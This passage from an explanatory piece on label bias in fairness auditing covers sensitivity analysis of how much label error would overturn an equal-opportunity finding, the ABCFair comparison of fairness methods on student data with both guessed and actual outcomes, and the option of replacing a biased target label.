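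This reports the uncertainty that a single corrected score would hide, although it does not solve the identification problem. It also shows what evidence would help. If 100 qualified people in B were wrongly labelled as unqualified, they make up one in seven of the 700 people with that label. Suppose the employer gives a trial to 20 of the 700, chosen at random, and none can do the job. That would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if one in seven were qualified, so the first developer should lower the probability of biased labels from 50 to about 4 per cent. Finding even one qualified person would rule out the possibility that nobody was wrongly labelled as unqualified.

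Twenty true outcomes are more informative here than a million more labels. The tax agency's random audits provide such outcomes on a large scale. But trials are expensive, and they would settle the question only if the people judging the work did not share the bias under investigation.

### How much label error would overturn a finding

When nobody can collect true outcomes, an analyst can at least work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kraus and Kern list it among the responses to label bias, citing Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020).

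Suppose an auditor finds that a model selects the strong applicants in both groups and therefore finds 84 per cent of the labelled positives in each. It appears to satisfy equal opportunity. Let t be this measured rate, m the share of B's qualified people whom the labels miss, and s the share of those missed people whom the model selects. Then

true positive rate in B = (1 − m)t + ms

The auditor knows t but not m or s. The table shows how large m would have to be for the true rate in B to fall 5 points below A's.

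| Assumption about the missed people | s | True rate in B if m = 25% | m that creates a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble B's labelled positives | 84% | 84% | None |
| They resemble B's labelled negatives | 50% | 75% | 15% |
| The model selects none of them | 0% | 63% | 6% |

The audit result holds if the omissions are random, no matter how many there are. If the missed people are the ones the model rejects, as in the original example, the result fails once the labels omit about one in seventeen qualified people. An auditor who reported this range would let readers debate specific questions, such as whether past assessors are likely to have missed that many qualified people with weak applications.

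The formula Wang and colleagues give for the true positive rate uses the assumption in the table's middle row. But the label errors they describe depend only on a person's group and true label, as in the top row. In this example, their formula would give a gap of about 9 points that does not exist.

### Testing corrections on data with two sets of labels

In most of the experiments above, researchers added the errors themselves. A more realistic test needs data in which each person has both a biased label and a better one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used such a dataset, covering 856 school students, to compare ten methods for making models fairer. The biased labels are other people's guesses about how each student would do, and the better labels are how the students actually did.

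The researchers trained the models on the guesses, as a developer with only biased labels would have to, and tested them against both the guesses and the students' actual results. The fairer models were less accurate at predicting the guesses, which is the trade-off that fairness research usually reports, but more accurate at predicting the actual results. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results.

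This is the best evidence here that a loss of accuracy on biased labels can be a sign of improvement. It should make us doubt rankings of fairness methods that rely only on recorded labels. But it comes from one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues say such datasets are rare. They also acknowledge that the school results may be biased too. The outcome probably depends on how the guesses were wrong. If people had guessed accurately and the groups had really differed, pushing the models towards equal results would have made them less accurate on both sets of labels.

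The paper also tests the methods on the newer census datasets, including ACSIncome, and states that these contain no label bias. That claim is reasonable if the aim is to predict recorded income, but not if income is used as a measure of merit.

### Changing the label instead

Developers who replace a biased label don't need to estimate how wrong it was. In the hospital study, switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, and this didn't require assuming that Black and White patients were equally ill. The developers had to assume that the new label was closer to medical need, but they could check this against blood tests and other evidence.

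Interviews by Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that changing the label is a realistic alternative to correcting it statistically, because data scientists already change their targets during a project. But the people they interviewed often did so to make prediction easier, as in the switch from heart disease to kidney function.

How well a model predicts a label is a poor guide to the label's validity, and can favor the less valid label. A team choosing between cost and illness on this basis would choose cost, because billing records are complete and past spending predicts future spending well. To narrow the construct gap, a team would have to compare candidate labels with outside evidence about the construct before training anything, and be willing to accept a model with a lower accuracy score.
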